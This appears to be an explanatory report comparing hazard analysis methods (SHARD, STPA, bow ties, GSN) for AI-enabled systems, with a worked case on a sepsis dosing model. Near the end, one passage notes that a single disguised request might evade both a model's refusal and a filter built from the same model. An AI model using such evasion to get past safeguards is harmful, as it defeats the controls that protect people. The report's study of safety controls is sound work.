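The standards seem to let the supplier and the hospital choose the analysis method. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the required process and documents without naming a method. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps in more detail and doesn't name one either. A team could therefore use SHARD, STPA or a bow tie, provided that it recorded the results in the hazard log.

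The standards define a "hazard" as "a potential source of harm to a patient". Habli and colleagues give the example of a patient receiving more than the intended dose of a drug. By this definition, the hospital should enter its top event, an urgent image still unread after the safe time, as the hazard. It should not copy across the bow tie's "hazard" box, which describes only the normal running of the queue.

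Habli and colleagues also used GSN to draw the argument that the standards imply. The main claim is that the system is safe to use in a defined care setting. The strategy is to work through the clinical risks in the hazard log and show that the remaining ones are acceptable. A risk is acceptable if it falls within limits set in advance or, where further control is not practicable, if the clinical benefits outweigh it. The X-ray bow tie would help support one claim in this argument, that the controls bring a risk within the limits. The team would still have to describe the setting, estimate the risk and weigh the benefits in other parts of the safety case.

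The study also looked at how well people made this argument in practice. In early 2016, 34 clinicians, engineers and safety assessors took part in three workshops, and safety experts from NHS Digital, the body then responsible for health service IT, reviewed 20 safety case reports. The reviewers found that teams used hazard logs widely and that clinicians were closely involved, but that the evidence was often too vague to show whether the argument held.

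Most of the weaknesses involved things that a bow tie does not show either. Hospitals sometimes adopted the manufacturer's hazard list without adapting it to their own wards. The most common controls were training and relying on clinicians' expertise, although participants considered training weak. There was little evidence of how well controls worked. Some teams decided on a risk rating first and then chose a severity and likelihood to match. They rarely recorded why they had accepted a risk, and it was not always clear who had approved it.

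One participant said that clinicians find errors harder to notice "where the results are wrong but plausible", which is also a concern for software in SHARD. A bow tie drawn from such a hazard log might show "radiologist notices the error" as a barrier and look sound even if radiologists would miss plausible errors.

NHS Digital chose both the participants and the reports, and only one person reviewed each report, so the study cannot show how common these problems were across England. Two of its authors worked for NHS Digital, which makes its criticisms more believable because the organisation had been promoting this approach to safety. The findings are ten years old but still worth a reviewer's attention, because focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 again said that the checks on compliance were too weak.

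The current versions of the standards, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. According to NHS England's review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" these versions, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. However, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that following them is "legally required". Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a duty to comply with such standards and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards.

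That revision has begun, and a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether the required safety documents should change, whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether the guidance should extend to AI. It has promised a report on the responses but does not appear to have published one yet. For now, the hospital would have to prepare its safety case under the 2018 versions, which NHS England says do not adequately address the risks of AI.

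## A worked case: AI advice on drug doses in sepsis

Researchers in York, Bradford and Cambridge applied SHARD, bow ties and a GSN argument to a real machine-learned model, testing the model as they went. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of each stage. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), adds the full SHARD tables and a revised argument.

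### The model and its place on the ward

Doctors treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by giving fluids through a vein. If the patient's blood pressure stays too low, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put the hospital death rate at over 40% for patients who reach this stage. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so several research groups have tried to find it with reinforcement learning.

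Jia and colleagues adapted a model that another group published in 2017. The model learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records, with each patient's stay divided into four-hour steps. At each step, it receives nearly 50 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and recommends one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. In training, the model gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if the patient had died, with smaller gains and losses for earlier signs of recovery or decline. It learned to estimate how many points each treatment would eventually bring, and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

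The published model was only a rule for choosing doses. The team's first document was a diagram of the clinical workflow, which added the people who would use the model. In the diagram, a doctor records a choice of doses, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Nurses give the drugs and adjust the doses at the bedside.

Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The team's design has the doctor choose a dose first, so that a later trial could measure how the advice affected doctors, including how often it turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The team suggested dropping this step once people had good reason to trust the model. That change would need its own safety analysis, because a doctor who has already chosen a dose is probably more likely to notice a strange recommendation.

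### Six hazards and 19 causes

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied SHARD to the vasopressor part of the workflow. They found six hazards:

- **Omission:** the patient gets no vasopressor.
- **Commission:** the patient gets a vasopressor without needing one.
- **Value:** the patient gets the wrong vasopressor.
- **Value:** the patient gets the wrong dose.
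- **Value:** the dose changes suddenly.
- **Late:** the patient gets the vasopressor too late.

They left out the guide word "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps. Keeping it and recommending further investigation would have been better.

The team then concentrated on sudden changes. Norepinephrine is a common vasopressor. The body clears half of it within seconds or minutes, so patients react quickly to a new dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. Two doses that are each acceptable can therefore be dangerous one after the other. The guide word "value" does not by itself prompt anyone to compare two doses, so the team needed to know that doctors normally change the dose gradually. Jia concluded that clinical knowledge was essential for judging both the effects and the causes of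 a hazard.

Working backward from the moment when a nurse gives the drug, the team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change.

| Where the cause arises | Causes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 6 | The line has a kink; the pump fails; a nurse miscalculates the dose |
| The doctor's final decision | 3 | The doctor does not check the current dose; the doctor accepts a sharp change that the model recommends |
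| The model | 5 | The inputs leave out something important; the training data are unsuitable |
| The patient's data | 5 | Someone enters another patient's details; a test result is wrong |

This table has two gaps. The team set aside one of the 19 causes, a sharp change in the doctor's own first choice, as outside the scope of the study. None of the team's five members was a nurse, although six of the causes arise while nurses are giving the drug.

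### From causes to requirements

The SHARD analysis identified what could go wrong but not what the developers should build. The team therefore wrote one overall requirement, that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice", and a more detailed one for each of the five causes in the model. The cost function in the third row is the quantity that training minimizes.

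| Cause in the model | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The inputs do not describe the patient well enough | The inputs must be sufficient for controlling sudden changes |
| The reward is too coarse | The reward must reflect the clinical outcome that doctors want |
| The cost function is unsuitable | The cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour |
| The training settings are poor | Developers must tune the settings on separate validation data |
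| The training data are unsuitable | Developers must select patients by a recognised definition of sepsis |

Only the requirements on inputs and the cost function led to changes aimed at sudden doses. The other three would apply to almost any model of this kind, though they can still matter for safety. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) shows this for the reward. In that study of past records, models rewarded for both pain relief and survival produced advice associated with fewer deaths, and the paper warns against rewarding pain relief alone. But a requirement for an "appropriate" reward does not specify which reward to choose.

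SHARD was little help in finding these five causes. Jia explains that the layers of a neural network are so densely connected that analysts cannot follow a flow through them, and that single neurons do too little for guide words to make sense. The machine-learning engineers had to supply the causes from their own knowledge. SHARD did help the team analyse the model's output, as it did with the X-ray score, and showed why a sharp change in that output would matter.

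### Testing and redesigning the model

The team judged that the original design met all five detailed requirements, then tested it on the records of 2,160 patients not used in training. They counted a change as sudden if the vasopressor dose rose or fell by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute from one four-hour step to the next. The table below also gives estimates, from Jia's thesis, of the average points each way of choosing doses would earn.

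| Who or what chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change | Share of patients | Estimated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Redesigned model | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

The original model recommended a sudden change for more than a third of patients, even though it supposedly met every detailed requirement. The requirements used words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", which left too much room for judgement. The test measured how often the model would produce the hazard, which the SHARD tables did not.

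They made two changes. First, they added an input that showed how the vasopressor dose had changed from the previous step. Earlier models of this kind had considered only the patient's current state, as Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Second, they added a penalty to the cost function:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

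The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the size of the change above that. The developers choose λ, which sets the penalty's weight relative to the model's other objectives.

The redesign reduced the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5%, but it also reduced the model's estimated advantage over doctors by roughly three-quarters, from about 3.7 points to 0.9. Jia thought the gain in safety justified the lost benefit. It probably did, because the benefit was much less certain than the danger. The points came from a simulation of patients' responses that the team had built from the same records, whereas doctors already knew that sudden changes could be harmful.

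Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the redesigned model met the overall requirement is hard to accept. The model recommended sudden changes for 170 patients, nearly three times as many as the 60 for whom doctors made them. The requirement gave no number for "close", so the team could decide after seeing the result that 8% was close to 3%. They should have set a limit before the test. They could also have checked whether the 170 patients included the 60 whose doctors had made a sudden change, perhaps for good reason.

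The threshold also misses some large jumps. The model's five vasopressor levels stand for doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 does not, because the change is only 0.746. The penalty ignores the same jumps, so the model could have lowered its count of sudden changes by making jumps that were almost as large. Jia plotted the largest change for each patient and found the sizes much more reasonable after the redesign, which suggests that this was not the main reason the count fell. A second count with a lower threshold would have made the result more convincing.

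### Two linked bow ties

The requirements and tests covered only the model. To show what else protected the patient from bad advice, the team drew two bow ties in NASA's AdvoCATE software. The top event of the first was a threat in the second.

| | First bow tie | Second bow tie |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | The model recommends a sharp change in dose | The patient receives a sudden change in dose |
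| Threats | The five causes in the model | The model's sharp recommendation, and bedside causes such as a kinked line |
| Barriers | Design considerations, data preparation, evaluation | Clinicians and their training, interpretability, infusion pump |

The threats came from the SHARD analysis, so a reader could check the diagrams against the numbered list of causes. The bow ties added the controls and their positions. For the threat of an unsuitable cost function, for example, the first diagram showed three controls, including the new penalty. Jia and colleagues found the diagrams useful for bringing together the work of clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning specialists.

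However, design, data preparation and evaluation all happen before the model gives any advice, so they fail the usual test for a barrier. Some of the threats are also the absence of these controls. For example, the control against the threat "Training settings not optimised" is to optimise the settings. Under the CCPS and EI rules, the first diagram might have no true barriers.

A true barrier would have been easy to add. Software can detect a sharp change in dose by subtracting the current dose from the recommended one, even though it cannot recognise a plausible but wrong X-ray score. It could then ask the doctor to confirm any change above a limit. This check would work against all five causes in the model and would not depend on the training data, though a wrong record of the current dose could defeat it. The thesis lists no such check among the controls on the model. SHARD's question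 about whether any check could detect a deviation leads directly to one.

Without it, people provided most of the protection against a sharp recommendation. The pump's alarm could reveal a kinked line, but the pump would deliver a badly chosen dose as instructed. Nurses could refer a concern back to the doctor, but this might be the same doctor who had already accepted the model's advice.

The "interpretability" barrier was meant to help the doctor judge that advice. The team trained simpler models to imitate the redesigned model's decisions and the doctors' decisions, then ranked the inputs by their influence. A score for organ failure ranked highest in both cases, which is medically sensible. But the simpler models predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, not how much. The ranking was also an average over many patients. It might increase a doctor's general confidence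 in the model, but it could not show whether a jump from 0 to 0.786 was right for a particular patient.

### The argument over six barriers

The GSN argument added the evidence that the bow ties lacked. Its main claim was that the team had controlled the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The argument then split into fluids and vasopressors, and each of those into separate hazards. For a sudden change of dose, it included a claim that the barriers were "diverse and effective" and a separate claim for each of the six barriers.

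The dose-change results supported the claim about evaluation, the ranking of inputs supported the claim about interpretability, and the method of choosing patients supported the claim about data preparation. The claim about design had four subclaims, one for each of the first four detailed requirements.

Diamonds marked the branch on fluids and the branch on the other five vasopressor hazards as undeveloped, so a reader could see that the team had argued only one hazard in full. The bow ties could not have shown this, because a hazard without a diagram does not appear in them.

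The argument that the barriers were diverse was weaker, because none of the six claims dealt with common causes of failure. The developers had trained, tuned and tested the model on MIMIC-III, so the claims about design, data preparation and evaluation all depended on the same database. If patients or treatment in an English hospital differed from those in the American records, all three claims could be wrong at once. The NASA team had written separate arguments for the independence of its barriers, and the sepsis case needed them too.

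Jia's thesis fixed a different weakness in the journal article, which had no separate claim for the overall requirement about sudden changes. Jia added one, supported it directly with the dose-change results, and used the estimated points as evidence of the model's general performance. This was an improvement because the original model's results had shown that meeting the detailed requirements did not guarantee meeting the overall one.

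AdvoCATE can generate an argument automatically from bow ties with built-in patterns, but Jia did not use this feature because the program's concepts suited aerospace better than healthcare. The team took the six barriers from the diagrams but still had to decide what to claim about them and what evidence would be enough.

### What the group did next

The team ran no clinical trial. They saw their analysis as preparation for a pilot study and then a randomised trial. Doctors had not used the redesigned model on patients, so nobody knew how often they would accept a sharp recommendation. Five years later, most evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment in sepsis still came from past records, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

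Some of the researchers next studied the AI Clinician, another reinforcement learning system for sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues took four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, then identified scenarios in which treatment would be unsafe (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the project also used AMLAS, the university's method for assuring machine-learned parts from first requirements through to deployment.

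*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) again used SHARD and bow ties, this time for software already in hospitals. The software, Paige Prostate Suite, marks areas of a biopsy slide that may contain cancer and grades any cancer it finds. It had regulatory approval, and three NHS trusts were trying it out. The team analysed its use at one of them.

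They first applied SHARD to the clinical workflow and found eight hazards, including a missed cancer on a slide and a marker that points to harmless tissue on a slide that does contain cancer. They then applied it to the technical workflow and found failures that could cause these hazards. One arose because the hospital did not allow the software to see patients' identities. The hospital's systems removed the identities from the images and matched the results to patients afterwards, so a mismatch could show a pathologist the wrong patient's result. The hospital's IT specialists dealt with this by creating a separate link for each patient.

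The team also compared its findings with the hazard log from the software's development and concluded that studying the deployment had revealed new hazards that developers could not have found. The comparison supports a more modest conclusion, because the team had mainly divided one general hazard into four more precise ones. The possible mismatch between patients and results is better evidence that a local analysis is valuable.

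Jia and colleagues still used a bow tie, but in a smaller role, as an illustration for the misplaced marker. It showed how a map of all the suspicious areas could limit the harm by encouraging pathologists to look beyond the marker. In an earlier study without the map, one pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to "benign" after the software pointed to harmless tissue. With the map, the team rated the severity as negligible, but accepted that the rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide. A bow tie for a missed cancer would have been more useful, since the team rated that hazard's severity as "significant", meaning death or permanent harm.

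Some of the controls in the diagram, such as model testing, user training and written instructions, are again not true barriers. Pathologists had to click a button to see the software's result, which gave them a chance to form their own opinion first. This is a weaker safeguard than the sepsis workflow, in which doctors had to record their own choice before seeing the model's.

The GSN argument had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the one for sepsis. It covered all eight hazards, but every claim at the lowest level was still marked undeveloped, because the evidence was to come from the hospital's safety staff and a wider evaluation. The team had too little data from daily use to calculate how often the hazards occurred. It also left open, for later research, whether pathologists would come to trust the software too much.

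## What comparisons of the methods have found

Jia and colleagues used SHARD, bow ties and GSN in sequence on the same sepsis model, so their work cannot show whether any of the three was unnecessary. To find that out, researchers have to apply two methods to the same system and see what each misses. Several have compared STPA with other hazard-finding methods, but very few have included bow ties.

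### Bow ties and STPA

Merrett and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing*, applied both methods to a small hydroponics installation to guide its design and testing. The installation grows plants in water instead of soil and controls the water's quality automatically. The bow tie had 22 preventive barriers and 7 recovery barriers (mitigation barriers in CCPS and EI's terminology). The STPA listed 204 causal factors, which are possible reasons for an unsafe control action. The team used these factors to create 94 countermeasures for the hardware, the software and the instructions to users.

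By this count, STPA produced 94 measures and the bow tie 29, but a barrier is a much larger unit than a countermeasure. In the X-ray queue, the radiographers' hourly sweep is one barrier. An STPA team might describe the same protection as four requirements: a radiographer must look through the images every hour, the screen must hide the scores, a radiologist must answer the phone, and somebody must cover breaks. Listing the protection as four entries instead of one does not make patients any safer.

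The extra detail helps designers. A programmer can build and test a screen that hides the scores, but "hourly sweep" leaves most of the design decisions open. Merrett and colleagues describe the barriers as broad requirements and the causal factors as specific ones. A manager who must keep the protections working might still prefer the 29 barriers.

STPA identified several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier in the bow tie. This is expected, since a bow tie has no procedure for searching for hazards. How much it matters depends on how serious those hazards were, which cannot be judged from their number. The bow tie had the advantage of separating measures that prevent a loss of control from those that help afterwards. A designer with a list of 94 countermeasures could easily overlook that nearly all of them act before control is lost.

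The totals also depend on who did each analysis, in what order and for how long. A team that has just drawn a bow tie starts its STPA knowing more about the system. The setting may matter too, since Merrett and colleagues presented the work at a European conference for users of STAMP. The study covered one small installation and had no independent list of its real hazards, so it gives little reason to rank the methods.

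*STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* (2020) compares ways of coordinating a group of mobile robots in a factory, rather than comparing STPA with bow ties. The researchers used STPA to find scenarios in which the robots could cause harm, then used bow ties to evaluate and classify those scenarios. They found that the classification made the STPA results easier to use in choosing between designs.

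### SHARD and STPA on two robots

Two teams have used SHARD and STPA together on robots that touch people. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues studied a two-armed robot that helps someone put on a jacket, a surgical gown or shoes. They drew the robot's actions as a flowchart and applied SHARD's five guide words at each of 20 points. SHARD worked well for the software but covered the user's behaviour only superficially, so they added STPA to study what the user might do wrong. They reported 105 hazards from robot errors using SHARD and 41 from user errors using STPA.

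These numbers are weak evidence of which method finds more. Five guide words at 20 points make 100 entries, close to the reported total, and the scale for rating the entries included "no hazard". The SHARD total therefore seems to depend mainly on the size of the flowchart. If the team had drawn ten larger steps, it would have reported about half as many entries. The STPA list was shorter partly because the team wanted only enough user errors to explore its ideas.

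One researcher carried out both analyses, and another then assessed how well the methods had worked. The team presents this separation as a protection against bias, but according to its statement of contributions, the first researcher also helped to analyse the findings. The team did not apply STPA to the robot's errors as thoroughly as it applied SHARD, or SHARD to the user's errors as thoroughly as it applied STPA.

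Delgado Bellamy and colleagues were concerned that both methods could miss other people and pets near the robot, the timing of actions that the robot and the user perform together, and effects that build up over months. For example, a robot that helps too often might make someone dependent on it, even if each act of help is correct. To find such effects, they suggested a new guide word, "periodically".

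That guide word might have helped with the X-ray queue by prompting someone to ask how months of use would change the way radiologists read the list.

Stefanakos and colleagues divided the work in much the same way for MammoBot, their robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. They applied SHARD to the workflow and the robot, then STPA to the actions of radiographers and patients. After the analyses, they tightened all 19 of their original requirements and added eight new ones, recording which method had led to each change.

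| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements, tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 13 | 7 | 7 | 27 |

Only SHARD led to a rule that a request to stop must reach the robot through a channel independent of the screen software. Only STPA led to a rule that the system must always show whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage. Both methods contributed to a lock on the X-ray machine, which opens only when the patient is in a stable position and has agreed, the robot's arms are still and the radiographer has confirmed.

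The split of 13 to 7 cannot show that SHARD is better at finding problems, because Stefanakos and colleagues deliberately limited STPA to people's actions and did not repeat the technical faults SHARD had already identified. A full STPA would also have covered the commands the software sends to the arms.

The table probably also understates how much the methods overlap, because at least two of the seven requirements it lists under STPA alone could reasonably go in the column for both. One is to check on the patient before each X-ray and each major change of position, but the team's SHARD recommendations already include a mandatory check before each new step, with the patient's explicit agreement. Another is a new requirement to show when an automated decision is still provisional, but the SHARD recommendations include showing a "stabilising" status until the robot has confirmed the patient's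 posture.

Stefanakos and colleagues believe they would probably have missed some hazards if they had used only one method. That is plausible, because STPA led them to consider radiographers and patients separately and to identify seven kinds of mistake that could recur throughout the procedure, including trusting the robot too much. Testing this belief, however, would require one team to apply SHARD to everything, including the people, and another to do the same with STPA. The robot was still a prototype, so nobody could compare either method's list of hazards with what went wrong in a hospital.

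### STPA against older methods

Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method, on the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. This part had both automatic and human controls. Leveson, who reports the study, calls it the most scientific comparison of the two methods so far.

A HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant started up. Its leaders had decades of experience, and other experts reviewed the results. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause, which the HAZOP had not identified, was a missing requirement that a valve supplying seal gas should close when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down.

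A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, without knowing about the fire and using only information from before the plant began operating. According to Leveson, the team anticipated the causes of the incident and recommended the corrections that the plant later had to make. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

STPA is well suited to finding the missed cause, because a valve that gets no command to close when a reactor stops is a clear example of an unsafe control action. The HAZOP also did not adequately cover operators' wrong assumptions about the automation, conflicting commands from different controllers, or common causes that defeat backup systems. All of these matter for systems that include AI.

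Still, the way the researchers chose the case favoured STPA. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and HAZOP and STPA would each find 90 of them, though not the same 90. Engineers carry out the HAZOP and correct the 90 flaws it reveals. Any later accident must come from one of the ten that remain. If STPA would find nine of those ten, then in nine cases out of ten a researcher who starts from an accident will see STPA find a flaw that HAZOP missed, even though the methods are equally good. If the plant had used STPA before the accident instead, the comparison would have favoured HAZOP in the same way.

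Leveson lists 11 kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not cover adequately, but does not list any that the STPA missed. A fairer count would include both. She says both methods found physical problems, such as a blocked valve, but does not say whether the STPA team found every physical problem that the HAZOP found.

The difference in effort may also be partly misleading. Half the people for half the time would mean a quarter of the working hours, but the HAZOP team was preparing a real plant for operation, and its work included a version of layers of protection analysis, in which engineers check whether each dangerous event has enough independent safeguards. The STPA team could also question people familiar with the system, who had to limit their answers to what was known before start-up. Anyone who knew about the fire might still have found it hard not to hint at it.

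The researchers also had ties to STPA, since one of them, John Thomas, wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. This does not make the result wrong, and it is serious that an expert HAZOP missed the cause of a real fire. The study is good evidence that STPA can find important problems after a competent HAZOP, and weaker evidence that STPA could replace one. It did not test a bow tie.

Leveson argues that many earlier comparisons were unfair to STPA because they matched HAZOP experts with people new to STPA, often on very simple systems. A less experienced team used STPA in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised. The thesis compared STPA with the standard risk assessment at an aerospace manufacturer that was introducing robots and driverless vehicles to its factory. In the standard method, a team goes through the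 tasks people do around a machine and rates the dangers of each.

Peper had a different team carry out each analysis, several months apart. The teams had similar mixes of skills and few members in common. A long-standing company expert led the standard assessment, while a newly trained employee led the STPA. Peper watched both teams at work, interviewed members and concluded that STPA was better suited to modern factories.

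The STPA team's inexperience makes its success more impressive, but the scoring favoured STPA. Peper and the company judged the quality of each method by whether it covered causes beyond hardware failure, the role of management, the influence of the environment and the reasons for people's mistakes. STAMP's supporters say older methods neglect these things. A company may rightly want them covered, but a method designed to cover them will score well. Peper also sorted the recommended measures by the usual order of preference, from removing a hazard down to relying on procedures. This is better than counting measures, since one design change can be worth more than ten warning signs.

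In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) used a theory of technology acceptance to judge the four methods in a study of automatic emergency brakes. These brakes use sensors to detect objects on the road, warn the driver and slow the car if a collision seems likely. Psychologists and business researchers use theories of technology acceptance to explain why people adopt a new tool, considering how useful people expect it to be, how much effort it takes and what support they have.

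This approach is relevant because a company gains little from a method that its engineers refuse to use. However, it cannot show which method finds more hazards, and engineers may most readily accept the method that raises the fewest awkward questions. Sun, Li and Zio also considered how engineers could combine the methods, which is sensible because the methods have different strengths.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared STPA with FMEA in a case study, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. The study did not include bow ties either.

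### Expert opinion on bow ties for AI

Because there have been so few tests of bow ties, much of the advice about using them for AI rests on expert opinion. The clearest criticism comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which treats bow ties as a key part of its approach to regulation. In September 2024 it held a two-day workshop at Gatwick for 21 members of SafeTeam, a project partly funded by the European Union. SafeTeam was developing AI tools to predict unstable landing approaches, assist air traffic controllers and assess the risks of drone flights.

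The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) reports that participants spent one day learning the bow-tie method, building bow ties and trying the method on one of their own AI tools, and a second day looking for ways to include human factors. They concluded that bow ties are not appropriate for assessing the risks of higher levels of automation.

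They objected that a bow tie shows cause and effect in straight lines. In their view, it could not represent AI systems that learn, give varying results or behave unexpectedly when they interact with other systems. Adding the relationship between people and machines made the analysis too complicated for the diagram. They also thought the method too rigid for AI safety work, in which teams repeatedly revisit their assessments.

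Some of these objections are stronger than others. Varying results need not be a problem, because bow ties have always included human barriers, and people vary too. The hospital could give its second X-ray model a miss rate if it measured the rate on the right images. Repeated revision is a burden for any method, since an STPA control structure also goes out of date when a system changes.

The objection about interaction is much stronger and resembles Leveson's complaint about linear causality. If false warnings from the landing tool led pilots to ignore the true ones, a bow tie would not show the connection. It also does not show the second X-ray model weakening the radiographers' sweep.

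The workshop did not test whether another method would work better. Its agenda included an hour and a half for applying bow ties to AI tools and more time the next day for human factors, but no session for trying another method, such as STPA, on the same tools. Much of the first day was spent teaching the basics, so some participants were probably new to bow ties and might have done better with practice.

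The consortium's recommendations are also more cautious than the workshop's conclusion. They are to consider alternatives to bow ties and find out which ones identify the main risks. The consortium says that its tools were too immature for it to tell which method would work best, and that the Civil Aviation Authority's specialists had not formally reviewed or endorsed the recommendations. The workshop's conclusion is therefore not a British ban on bow ties for AI in aviation.

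The list of alternatives is an odd mixture. STPA and FRAM help analysts find how a system could become dangerous, and a Bayesian network helps them estimate how likely an event is under different conditions. GSN is a notation for arguments and does neither, so a team that replaced its bow tie with GSN would still need another method to find the hazards. The consortium also suggests fault trees and FMEA as additional tools for examining people and machines together. A fault tree traces causes much as the left side of a bow tie does, so it is hard to see why straight lines should rule out bow ties but not fault trees.

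Writers on general-purpose AI have viewed bow ties more favourably. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews methods from other industries for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It recommends bow ties as a systematic way for these companies to examine their controls. It describes STPA as "much more sophisticated and complicated", which is a fair warning for companies new to both methods.

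*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes bow-tie analysis and STPA as ways to assess controls, but notes that STPA also treats interactions between components as possible causes of harm. Its bow-tie example begins with a model that can produce harmful outputs. The top event is the model giving someone instructions for making a biological weapon, and the consequences include people building and using one.

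An AI company that drew this diagram could have the same problem as the hospital with its two X-ray models. If it relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests and on a filter built from the same model to block dangerous answers, the diagram would show two barriers, but one disguised request might get past both.

These recommendations do not necessarily conflict with SafeTeam's conclusion. The review for AGI companies recommends bow ties for examining controls, whereas the workshop considered whether they could deal with all the risks of an advanced automated system. Neither the recommendations nor the conclusion is based on a test that measured the results of people using the two methods.

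*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models cannot be highly confident in a safety case unless they have searched for hazards systematically, and that STPA would inform their risk assessments better than unstructured analysis. Developers can also use STPA to study how a model interacts with the people and software around it, even while its internal workings remain hard to understand. The argument is persuasive but limited, because unstructured analysis is a weak alternative. A team could also search systematically with SHARD, then use a bow tie to check the controls.

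### How to test a bow tie fairly

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a bow tie against another method on an AI system. Such a test should be possible. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports an experiment on STPA and other methods for safety-critical software.

To compare SHARD with STPA, researchers could ask independent experts to put a range of flaws into the design of an AI-enabled system. Some flaws should concern single messages, and others how people respond to the system over time. Several teams would then use each method, with equal training and a fixed number of hours. The researchers would count how many of the serious flaws each team found and how many of its warnings were false. Because the experts would choose the flaws before any analysis began, the test would avoid the problem at the fertiliser plant,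 where the accident had to be something the HAZOP had missed.

A bow tie would probably do badly in that experiment, but the result would not be very interesting because the method is not meant for finding unknown hazards. A more useful experiment would test whether the diagram helps people understand controls already identified. Researchers could give half of a group of hospital managers the X-ray bow tie and the other half the same information in a table, then tell them that no radiologist was available for the next two hours and ask which protections still worked. The correct answer would exclude both barriers against a low score, along with several others. If the managers with the bow tie were no quicker or more accurate than those with the table, the usual argument for drawing bow ties would be much weaker.

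## Choosing and combining the methods for an AI-enabled system

Nobody has fairly tested SHARD, STPA and bow ties against one another on an AI-enabled system, so a team has to choose based on what it still needs to find out and what kind of system it has. Most teams will need more than one method, though rarely in equal depth.

### The decision procedure

If a manager asks the hospital's safety team for a bow-tie diagram of the X-ray queue, the team should, before drawing it, ask what the manager is unsure about.

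- If nobody is sure what can go wrong, the team needs SHARD or STPA.
- If the team knows what can go wrong but not whether the controls are good enough, it needs a bow tie, along with measurements of how often each barrier fails.
- If the analysis is finished and a reviewer wants reasons to believe it, the team needs a written safety argument, in GSN or ordinary prose.

The order of the methods matters because a bow tie can't show whether the controls are enough against a threat that nobody has found. To check with little effort whether the search for hazards is finished, two people who know the system can separately list the ways it could do harm. If one lists 10, the other lists 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The two people have found 14 between them, so about 6 are still missing.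 The true number is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same obvious dangers.

The team should then ask four questions about the system:

1. Does information follow a fixed route, or do several people and machines control the same thing? SHARD suits fixed routes, and STPA suits shared control.
2. What do people have to do? If the design relies on someone noticing the AI's mistakes, the team should apply STPA to that person's work, even if it uses SHARD for everything else.
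3. How often does the model change? If it changes every month, the team should keep its findings about the model separate from the rest, so that it can redo them alone. It should also prefer controls that work whatever the model does, such as a maximum wait.
4. Do any controls act while the system is running? If so, a bow tie will help staff to look after them. If the only controls are training, testing and data preparation, the diagram will have no true barriers, and a list of requirements would be more honest.

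| System | First choice | Supplement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model in a set workflow | SHARD | STPA for the people who rely on the output, then a bow tie | There are few flows, and the team can draw all of them |
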